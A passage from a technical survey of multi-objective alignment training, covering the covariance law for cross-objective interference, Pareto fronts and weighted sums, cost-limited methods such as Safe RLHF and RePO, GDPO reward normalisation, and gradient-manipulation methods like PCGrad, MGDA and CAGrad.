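For groups of eight, this is about 99% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 8% when $p$ is 0.99. A safety reward that 99% of responses earn would therefore have no gradient in about 92% of groups. The batch would show little conflict between safety and helpfulness, but only because the safety objective rarely contributed a gradient.

### The covariance law

Training follows the combined score, so the angle between two objectives' gradients does not determine whether either one improves or gets worse. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) derive a separate condition for each objective to explain cross-objective interference, in which training on a combined score improves some objectives while others get worse.

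Let $S(x,y)$ be the combined score, for example $\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$, and let $p(y)$ be the current probability of response $y$ to a given prompt. Lu and Jiang consider one training step that raises the average of $S$ while paying a KL penalty of weight $1/\eta$ for moving away from the current policy. This is the KL-penalised objective again, with the current policy as the reference, so the new policy is

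$$p^+(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{\eta S(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\, e^{\eta S(y')}}$$

For a small step, $e^{\eta S}$ is about $1 + \eta S$, and the denominator is about $1 + \eta \bar S$, where $\bar S$ is the average combined score. The new probability is then approximately

$$p^+(y) \approx p(y)\,\big(1 + \eta\,(S(y) - \bar S)\big)$$

Responses with above-average combined scores become more likely and the others less likely. Multiplying by the reward $r_m$ of one objective and summing over all responses gives the change in that objective's average:

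$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[r_m] \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_m\,(S - \bar S)\big] = \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, S)$$

With many prompts, the change is the average of this covariance across them. To first order, an objective improves if responses with higher combined scores also tend to score higher on that objective, and gets worse if they tend to score lower.

For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term per objective:

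$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, S) = w_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \ne m} w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

The first term is never negative. An objective gets worse only when its conflicts with the others outweigh its own weight and variance.

If the model gives each of the three answers about Tylenol a third of the time, equal weights produce covariances of −0.02 for helpfulness, +0.04 for harmlessness and +0.06 for honesty. Helpfulness falls at first because the update moves probability away from answer A, the most helpful by that rater's standard. A weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.1 on each of the others reverses all three signs, giving covariances of +0.07, −0.03 and −0.06.

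These values depend on the current policy, and their signs can change during training. With equal weights, helpfulness first falls from 0.53 to 0.50, at which point answer C, the correction, is four times as likely as answer A. Further training mostly replaces the bare refusal with the correction, which is more helpful. Helpfulness then rises towards 0.6, above its starting value, so the law correctly predicts the direction of the first step but not that of the whole run.

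Lu and Jiang's own example has just two responses, one good and one bad by the standard of objective $m$. If $p$ is the probability of the bad one, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, S) = p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})(S_{\text{good}} - S_{\text{bad}})$$

This is negative whenever the combined score ranks the bad response higher. For instance, the good response might be correct but long, and the bad one wrong but short. With a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on conciseness, the correct response scores 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. Each step raises the log-odds of the wrong response by $\eta$ times the 0.2 difference in score. If $\eta$ is 1 and the model starts out correct 90% of the time, its accuracy falls to 50% after 11 steps and 10% after 22, while the combined score rises throughout.

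The derivation changes response probabilities directly and separately for each prompt, but an actual gradient step changes shared parameters, so its effect also depends on how the directions $u_n$ overlap. Lu and Jiang assume that every response has its own adjustable parameter and recover the covariance formula for natural-gradient steps, which correct for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities. They also prove that clipping preserves a predicted improvement if it removes a small enough part of the gradient. Neither result fully covers an ordinary gradient step on a language model.

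### Tests of the covariance law

Lu and Jiang trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check. They gave equal weight to instruction following, helpfulness and conciseness. The helpfulness reward depended only on word count, rising with length to a maximum at 150 words. The conciseness reward favored responses shorter than the running average, so these two objectives pushed length in opposite directions by design.

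Under one weighting method, the covariance between helpfulness and the combined score was negative on about 42% of training prompts, compared with less than 1% for conciseness. On test prompts, helpfulness fell 0.04 from its starting value, while instruction following rose 0.19. Conciseness could not improve because it started at its maximum. The pattern was nearly the same with two other weighting methods.

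This is weaker support than it may seem. The law concerns the average covariance over prompts, not the share of prompts where it is negative. The average for helpfulness was slightly positive, at 0.0003, so the law, strictly applied, predicts a very small improvement. Helpfulness instead declined by 0.04, only slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.03 across three runs. The result fits a looser reading of the law, that an objective with almost no covariance makes no reliable progress.

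Several other objectives fell despite positive covariance. The table shows results with equal weights. The first value is peak accuracy during training for mathematics and the value before training for the other tasks.

| Task and objective | Prompts with negative covariance | Change in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500), accuracy | 0.0% | 0.50 to 0.36 |
| Coding (MBPP), programs that pass the tests | 0.0% | 0.57 to 0.42 |
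| Summaries (XSum), coverage of the reference summary | 1.9% | 0.24 to 0.05 |
| Safety prompts (PKU-SafeRLHF), helpfulness | 28.6% | 0.39 to 0.72 |

In the coding task, programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens, and the summaries shrank from 44 to about 4. The error was in the opposite direction on the safety prompts, where helpfulness, again measured by word count, rose substantially although its average covariance was slightly negative (−0.0001).

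The usual instability of reinforcement learning explains only part of the fall in mathematical accuracy. When Lu and Jiang trained the same model on accuracy alone, its accuracy fell 0.06 from its peak, compared with 0.14 when they trained it on accuracy, clarity and conciseness together. Most of the loss therefore came from combining the objectives, even though the covariance did not predict it.

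According to Lu and Jiang, these misses occur because the law describes a single small step. Shared parameters are another possible reason. If short answers score well on easy problems, an update can also shorten answers on hard problems, where the model needs the extra steps. The covariance computed from each prompt's own samples would not include this effect.

In some runs, the covariance was larger while the model was improving. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps and then levelled off. The covariance averaged 0.057 during the rise and 0.009 afterwards. Part of this drop is expected regardless of the other objectives, because the variance of a right-or-wrong reward shrinks when nearly all answers are right.

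Lu and Jiang also measured the cosines between the objectives' gradients while training three models on mathematics. The cosines were mostly non-negative and approached zero, even in models whose accuracy later fell. If every cosine is non-negative and every weight is positive, a small step along the weighted sum cannot harm any objective on that batch to first order. In that case, the fall in accuracy must have come from something this calculation leaves out, such as the size of the actual steps, noise in the sampled gradients, or effects on prompts outside the batch.

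## Combining several scores of a response into one

Training with different weights in a weighted sum leads to different trade-offs between the objectives, but some Pareto optimal trade-offs may not be the best outcome under any weights. This can happen with an under-sized multi-task network, because the set of outcomes it can attain can have valleys in its surface. The set has no valleys for a policy that can give any response with any probability, so every Pareto optimal trade-off is a best outcome under some weights.

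### Trade-offs that no weights select

Hu and colleagues found that the valleys appear in their linear model when the shared layer has fewer features than there are tasks. For example, a layer with one feature might be shared by three tasks, whose targets have length 1 and are about 102° apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −0.2. Each task's loss is again 1 minus the squared length of its target's projection onto the feature.

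| Feature | Loss, task 1 | Loss, task 2 | Loss, task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ignores task 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ignores task 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Ignores task 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Average of the last three | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The balanced feature is Pareto optimal, because no other single feature does better on one task without doing worse on another. Its weighted loss is 0.64 for any weights that add up to 1. On each task, the average loss of the three lopsided features is 0.60, so under any such weights at least one of them has a weighted loss of 0.60 or less. Minimizing a weighted sum therefore never selects the balanced feature.

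The valley comes from the heads' ability to reverse a feature's sign. As the feature turns through every direction, the three projections trace out a smooth ellipsoid with no valleys. But a projection of −0.6 is as good as one of 0.6, so the negative parts of the ellipsoid fold over onto the positive part. This gives four overlapping surfaces with three tasks, and $2^{k-1}$ with $k$ tasks. The Pareto front consists of pieces of several surfaces, with creases where they meet. The balanced outcome lies where three surfaces meet, at the bottom of a valley. Optimising a weighted sum can only find points that a flat plane can touch from outside the set, so it cannot reach the balanced outcome.

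For a single feature, Hu and colleagues prove that weighted sums reach the whole front only if reversing the signs of some targets can remove every negative inner product. Two tasks always meet this condition, but the three tasks above do not, because reversing one target changes the sign of two inner products and leaves the third negative. A similar condition applies when the layer has one fewer feature than there are tasks. Hu and colleagues expect the same for the widths in between but have not proved it. The proofs that these conditions are necessary assume that the front is connected and not degenerate.

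They then trained such a network to predict three of the torques in a robot arm. With 100,000 random choices of weights, the solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. Two methods that search for a direction improving every task at once found balanced solutions.

Another possible remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to train the three lopsided networks and pick one at random for each input. The expected loss is then 0.60 on every task, lower than the balanced network's 0.64. Hu and colleagues show that this randomisation fills in the valleys in the front, so weighted sums can again reach all of it.

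### Policies that already choose at random

A language model samples its responses, so it randomises without any extra machinery. The expected score of a policy on objective $i$ is

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x,y)\Big]$$

The expected score on each objective is linear in the policy's probabilities. If one policy follows $\pi_a$ with probability $t$ and $\pi_b$ otherwise, its expected score is $t J_i(\pi_a) + (1-t) J_i(\pi_b)$ on every objective. Every point on the line segment between two attainable outcomes is therefore attainable, so the set of attainable outcomes is convex. By a standard theorem about convex sets, every Pareto optimal outcome maximizes the weighted sum of scores for some choice of weights.

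*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example with three actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). No weighted sum with nonnegative weights ranks the third action highest, but it is Pareto optimal among policies that always take the same action. If policies can choose at random, it is no longer Pareto optimal, because choosing between the first two actions with equal probability averages (1.5, 1.5).

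On a straight stretch of the front, one particular set of weights makes every point equally good, and any other weights lead to one of the two ends. A developer who varies the weights would therefore see the policy jump from one end to the other. The KL penalty prevents this because the regularised optimum is unique and shifts gradually with the weights.

The argument concerns probability distributions, and a network with limited parameters may be unable to produce the mixture. Consider a model that writes two words, each independently "a" with probability $p$ and "b" otherwise. Suppose "a a" scores 1 on the first objective, "b b" scores 1 on the second, and everything else scores 0. The expected scores are $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.5$ both are 0.25, and for this model every value of $p$ is Pareto optimal. But the weighted sum $w p^2 + (1-w)(1-p)^2$ is convex in $p$, so its maximum is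 always at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$.

If the second word could depend on the first, the model could write "a a" half the time and "b b" the other half, scoring 0.5 on each objective. Real language models condition each token on the earlier ones, so they can come much closer to an arbitrary distribution. A developer can also produce the mixture by training two models and choosing between them at random.

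### The claim that fixed weights cannot find balanced models

Papers on alignment often state that weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that fixed weights "provably fail" on non-convex fronts, and gives this as a reason to change the weights during training. It cites the 2014 survey and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021).

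Both of these works claim only that weighted sums can miss part of the front when the policy must be deterministic. If the policy can choose randomly, the solutions found by weighted sums, together with mixtures of them, cover the whole front. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) also states that the two sets are equal for stochastic policies. A language model is a stochastic policy, so the cited theory does not support the claim for expected rewards.

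Lu and colleagues' better argument is that the map from a network's parameters to its expected rewards is not convex. The two-word model shows that this can create valleys, but it doesn't prove that large language models have them, or that a balanced model lies at the bottom of one.

Their experiments do not settle the question either. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared their methods with three sets of fixed weights. One method multiplies the combined reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that is larger when the model has just extended the front. With GRPO and extra weight on accuracy, this method raised average accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and shortened responses. With more weight on conciseness and clarity, it lengthened responses from 650 to 731 tokens.

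This method leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged, so any gain cannot come from reaching a trade-off that those weights rule out. The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which cancels any factor common to the whole group. The differences in the GRPO runs may therefore be mostly due to chance.

Lu and colleagues also give a more practical reason for changing the weights. Some objectives are easier to learn than others, and fixed weights keep rewarding an objective after it has stopped improving. This probably slows training, which is a different problem from a trade-off being unreachable.

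### A good average with bad responses

Even if weighted sums can reach every optimal average, the average may be the wrong thing to optimise. Suppose users often ask a model how thieves steal cars, and each answer has a cost that measures how harmful it is, with a cost above 0 counting as unsafe. One policy gives full instructions half the time (helpfulness 1, cost 5) and flatly refuses the other half (helpfulness 0, cost −10). Another always gives a general overview (helpfulness 0.5, cost −2.5). Both policies have the same average helpfulness and cost, but the first gives an unsafe answer half the time.

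Both policies have an average helpfulness of 0.5 and an average cost of −2.5. No rule based only on these averages can distinguish them, even though one policy gives instructions to half of the people who ask.

Hayes and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying a utility function $u$, which turns several scores into one number:

$$\underbrace{u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}]\big)}_{\text{scalarised expected returns}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{r})\big]}_{\text{expected scalarised returns}}$$

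Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of scores. The left-hand version averages each score over the outcomes and then evaluates the averages, while the right-hand version evaluates each outcome and then averages the evaluations. In the paper's example, a commuter with a flexible employer can be late on some days if they are usually on time, so the left-hand version fits. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be good, so the right-hand version fits. The right-hand version also fits a patient who receives one treatment, because a good average over other patients doesn't help if this patient's result is bad.

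For the car question, let $u$ be the helpfulness if the cost is at most 0, and 0 otherwise. Applying $u$ to each policy's average helpfulness and average cost gives 0.5 for both policies. Applying $u$ to each response and then averaging still gives 0.5 for the overview policy, but gives 0 for the alternating policy, because each of its answers is either unsafe or unhelpful.

With a weighted sum, averaging each score across responses and then combining the averages gives the same result as combining each response's scores first. To prefer the overview here, the developer has to apply a nonlinear rule to each response's scores before averaging.

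Hayes and colleagues warn that nonlinear rules are awkward in reinforcement learning, because many methods rely on splitting the total reward into the part already received and the part still to come. This is less of a problem for a language model that receives one score at the end of its response, because ordinary training can maximise $u(\mathbf{r}(x,y))$ like any other reward. The difficulty would return if harm built up over a long conversation.

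### Putting a limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed weight on harmlessness with a limit on harm. A reward model $R$ scores helpfulness, and a separate cost model $C$ scores harm. The cost model learns from comparisons and from labels marking single responses as safe or unsafe, so that a cost of 0 separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

The goal they first write down is to maximise helpfulness with $C(y,x) \le 0$ for every response. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they train on a weaker condition:

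$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. Training then alternates between improving the policy on $R - \lambda C$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. At any given moment the policy is still learning from a weighted sum, but the developer chooses the limit and the training procedure finds the weight.

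Three rounds of this training reduced the share of harmful responses from the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human annotators, who also found the final model more helpful. Each round also brought new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts from red teaming, so the limit was not the only cause of these improvements.

Dai and colleagues also compared one round of their method with training under seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one objective to the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one. They tried no weights between 2 and 5. For an unrestricted policy, some fixed weight should lead to the same optimum as the limit on cost, so the adjustable weight probably did better because the method finds a suitable value and changes it during training.

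A limit on the average cost allows very safe responses to make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If the costs on two prompts are −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the model meets the limit, although one response is unsafe. In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make it any safer.

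Their method, RePO, penalises each violation separately:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\, 0)\big]$$

(The KL penalty is left out here.) A response with a cost of −10 now counts the same as one with a cost of −1, so it cannot offset an unsafe response. In practice, safe responses in a batch train the model only on helpfulness, and unsafe ones train it on both scores. The weight $\lambda$ never falls, but it has an upper limit.

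| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness reward | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
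| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a clear example of compensation. Nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe, but its average cost was far below 0 because the low costs of other responses offset theirs. RePO did better on every measure in the table, but still only 91–96% of its responses were safe.

GPT-4's lower figures are a reason for caution about the cost model's figures, since the cost model was used both to train the models and to grade them. Some of the gap may also come from the prompts, since GPT-4 judged responses to a mostly different set. The comparison on Llama is fairer than the one on Alpaca, because Peng and colleagues trained both Llama versions themselves, but for Alpaca they used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released.

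Later methods strengthen the constraint on average cost in other ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists HC-RLHF, which requires a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's safe-completion training also combines the scores of each response, multiplying a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, to get the reward $r = h \cdot s$. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0 and 1, and a refusal that suggests safe alternatives scores 0.3 and 1. A weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 ranks the full answer first if the weight on helpfulness exceeds about 0.59. The product ranks the refusal with alternatives first, with a reward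 of 0.3, because the other two responses get 0.

Multiplying the scores also makes the gain from added helpfulness depend on safety. Raising helpfulness by 0.1 increases the product by $0.1s$, where $s$ is the safety score, so the model gains little by adding detail to an unsafe answer but gains the full 0.1 by making a safe answer more helpful.

But multiplying the scores does not enforce a minimum level of safety. A borderline answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets 0.45, more than the fully safe refusal's 0.3. A useless refusal also scores as low as a dangerous answer, so the method relies on Yuan and colleagues' broad definition of helpfulness, which gives good refusals some credit.

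Human raters scored responses, and a reasoning model also graded four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or harmful purpose. On openly malicious prompts, safety stayed about the same overall, but the helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

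On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, however, the new model gave unsafe responses slightly more often than the refusal-trained one. A reward that gives partial credit to borderline answers could explain this, although Yuan and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They argue that the additional failures are probably minor, and the unsafe responses in the controlled comparison did become less severe.

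The deployed models, GPT-5 and o3, differed more than the controlled pair. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, gave the lowest safety rating half as often to GPT-5 as to o3. In the controlled pair, that rating became a third less common.

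By August 2026, *ALTSTEER* (2026) had described a growing line of research that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

### Scores on different scales

Any rule that adds scores also depends on their scales. The original GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average total score from the response's total and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose it samples two responses, and each can earn a reward of 1 for each of two criteria. If their totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average and standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. The update is therefore the same whether the better response met one more criterion or two.

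Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed normalising each reward separately before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is reward $i$ for response $j$, and the mean and standard deviation are over the group. A second normalisation over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. The table shows the advantages before that step.

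| Rewards, response 1 | Rewards, response 2 | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last row, each reward favours a different response, and the rewards still cancel under GDPO, which changes the scale of each reward but does not resolve output conflict. Liu and colleagues write that three responses with totals of 1 each can receive non-zero advantages, for instance when the rewards are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their formula gives zero for all three, because the second reward is the exact reverse of the first and their normalised values cancel. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards give every response in a group the same total. If the totals vary within the group, responses with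 equal totals can receive different advantages. Suppose only the first of four responses earns one reward, and only the second and third earn the other. The first and second responses both total 1, but their advantages are about 0.63 and 0.37, because the rarer reward counts for more.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the weights from prompt to prompt. Suppose a safety reward is 1 for seven responses in a group of eight and 0 for the eighth. The unsafe response then has a normalised score of −2.47, while an even split would give each unsafe response only −0.94. A rare failure therefore counts for more, which a developer may well want. But normalisation also magnifies a difference in helpfulness of only a hundredth of a point across eight responses, even if it is just noise in the reward model.

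### What GDPO's experiments found

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and correct formatting of 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. The correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward because its range is six times as wide.

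In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong school students, and the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
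| DeepSeek-R1-7B, too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GRPO and GDPO both shortened responses at some loss of accuracy, but GDPO lost less. On easier tests their accuracies were closer, and GRPO's was sometimes slightly higher. In coding, which added a third reward for programs that run without errors, the two methods' programs passed a similar share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs and fewer of its responses were too long. None of the tasks involved safety.

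The experiments also show that adjusting weights can be a poor way to control the result. The length reward is much easier to earn than the correctness reward, and the models earned nearly all of it within about 100 steps while their accuracy dropped. Reducing its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, and only reducing it to 0.25 had a clear effect. So developers may have trouble finding suitable weights even when they exist.

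Liu and colleagues got better results by counting the length reward only when the answer was correct, which for rewards of 0 and 1 is the same as multiplying the two rewards. With this rule, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of responses exceeded the length limit. With GRPO, the same rule gave 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of responses exceeded the limit.

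### Balancing losses and balancing rewards

Multi-task learning has a similar problem with scale. If one task's loss is in the hundreds and another's is below 1, the first task dominates the trunk's gradient. Loss balancing corrects this, for instance by dividing each loss by its typical size or adjusting the weights during training so that the tasks progress at similar rates. Lu and colleagues' second method similarly adjusts the weights on rewards, giving more weight to the objectives whose improvement contributes most to the model's overall performance.

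With separate heads and a wide enough trunk, every task can reach its own lowest training loss. Multiplying one loss by ten changes how training gets to that optimum but not where it is. In a narrow trunk, the scale of each loss also affects which features the trunk keeps.

When several objectives score the same response, the scales of the scores can determine which response gets the highest total, however large the model is. Suppose helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and harmlessness from 0 to 1. A harmful full answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a safe partial answer scores 6 and 1. The sums are 10 and 7, so training favours the full answer. If the developer divides helpfulness by 10, the sums become 1 and 1.6, and training favours the partial answer.

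## How gradient-manipulation methods behave on same-response objectives

The simplest way to train on several objectives is to add or average their gradients. Gradient-manipulation methods compute each objective's gradient separately, then look for a combination that harms none of them, or at least harms them less. The best known are PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad. Multi-task learning researchers developed PCGrad and CAGrad and borrowed MGDA from general multi-objective optimisation. Others have since adapted all three to alignment.

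Let $g_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$, negated if the objective is a loss, so that it points in the direction of fastest improvement. Each method combines these vectors into one update $d$. A small step of size $\eta$ along $d$ improves objective $i$ by about $\eta\langle g_i, d\rangle$.

### PCGrad

Yu and colleagues do not think conflicting gradients are harmful in themselves, because the average gradient still lowers the average loss. The trouble starts when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. The longer gradient then dominates the update, and because of the curvature, the step helps that task less than its gradient predicts and hurts the other task more. PCGrad removes the conflict as follows:

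1. For each task $i$, start with $g_i' = g_i$.
2. Go through the other tasks $j$ in random order. Whenever $\langle g_i', g_j\rangle$ is negative, replace $g_i'$ with

$$g_i' - \frac{\langle g_i', g_j\rangle}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$$

3. Add up the results: $d = \sum_i g_i'$.

The replacement removes the component of $g_i'$ that points against $g_j$ and keeps the component perpendicular to $g_j$. Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are. With three or more tasks, a later replacement can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed.

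### MGDA

A weighted sum of losses needs weights, and finding good ones takes either an expensive search or a rule of thumb. Sener and Koltun therefore brought Jean-Antoine Désidéri's multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) into multi-task learning. It chooses new weights at every step:

1. Compute every task's gradient on the shared parameters.
2. Find the weights that solve

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

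3. Update the shared parameters along $d = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$.

$d$ is the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. If $d$ is not zero, a small enough update with it improves every task, because $\langle g_i, d\rangle$ is at least $\|d\|^2$ for each $i$. If this inner product were smaller, shifting some weight towards $g_i$ would give an even shorter vector. If $d$ is zero, the parameters are at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step improves every task.

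For two tasks, the weight on the first task's gradient is $\langle g_2 - g_1, g_2\rangle / \|g_1 - g_2\|^2$, clipped to $[0, 1]$. For more than two, Sener and Koltun repeatedly shift weight to the task whose gradient has the smallest inner product with the current weighted combination.

The backward pass, which works back through the network from a loss to its gradient, takes the most computation. MGDA needs one per task, which roughly multiplies the training time by the number of tasks. When the tasks have separate heads, Sener and Koltun avoid this by solving MGDA's optimization problem with the gradients at the trunk's output, which take little computation, and then running a single backward pass through the trunk.

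### CAGrad

MGDA and PCGrad can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, and which one they reach depends on where training starts. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on a problem with two parameters and five starting points. Plain gradient descent got stuck in two of the five runs. MGDA and PCGrad reached the Pareto set in all five, but at different points.

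Their method, CAGrad, therefore stays close to the average gradient $g_0$. Within a limited distance of it, CAGrad looks for the update that does most for the worst-off task:

$$\max_d\; \min_i\, \langle g_i, d\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|, \qquad 0 \le c < 1$$

In practice, it works like this:

1. Compute every gradient $g_i$ and their average $g_0$.
2. Find weights $w$, non-negative and summing to 1, that minimise $\langle g_w, g_0\rangle + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|g_w\|$, where $g_w = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
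3. Update along $d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\, g_w / \|g_w\|$.

The search in step 2 is over one number per task, however many parameters the network has. Setting $c$ to 0 gives the plain average, and a very large $c$ would approximate MGDA. When $c$ is below 1, the update is zero only if $g_0$ is zero. CAGrad therefore converges to a stationary point of the average loss, as plain gradient descent does, although the guaranteed rate of convergence falls as $c$ rises.

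CAGrad also needs a backward pass per task, but it can use a random sample of the tasks at each step. With 50 robot-control tasks, an update took 59.8 seconds with PCGrad, 27.8 with CAGrad, and 11.4 with CAGrad when it sampled eight tasks per step.

### Opposite advantages on one response

When objectives score a response as a whole, their gradients all lie along one direction $u$, the one that makes the response more likely. Suppose $u$ has length 1 and a response has an advantage of 2 under the first objective and −1 under the second. Then $g_1 = 2u$ and $g_2 = -u$.

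| Method | Calculation | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $2u - u$ | $u$ |
| Plain average | $(2u - u)/2$ | $0.5u$ |
| PCGrad | $(2u - 2u) + (-u + u)$ | $0$ |
| MGDA | $\tfrac13(2u) + \tfrac23(-u)$ | $0$ |
| CAGrad | $0.5u + 0.5c\,(-u)$ | $0.5(1-c)u$ |

The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so when PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each, nothing is left. CAGrad puts all its correction weight on the second objective, which the average update harms, but this only shortens the step. With $c = 0.4$, the update shrinks from $0.5u$ to $0.3u$. The second objective then loses 0.3 per unit of step size instead of 0.5, and the first gains 0.6 instead of 1. Even this difference may disappear under Adam, the optimiser that Liu and colleagues use, because Adam rescales steps by the recent size of the gradients and would cancel a uniform shortening.

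No method could improve both objectives. Along any direction $d$, the first objective changes by $2\langle u, d\rangle$ and the second by $-\langle u, d\rangle$. These changes have opposite signs unless $\langle u, d\rangle$ is zero, in which case neither objective changes.

PCGrad and MGDA return zero when two advantages have opposite signs, whatever their sizes. For example, if $g_1 = 100u$ and $g_2 = -0.01u$, the very slight disadvantage under one objective cancels the large advantage under the other.

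A zero update doesn't change how likely the response is. The false list of reasons why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol had an advantage of +0.37 for helpfulness and −0.60 for honesty. If the model were trained on that answer with PCGrad or MGDA, using those two objectives, it would keep giving the answer as often as before. Updates also shrink to zero when both objectives have reached their best values, so a developer who watches only the size of the updates cannot tell whether the objectives have been optimized or still conflict.

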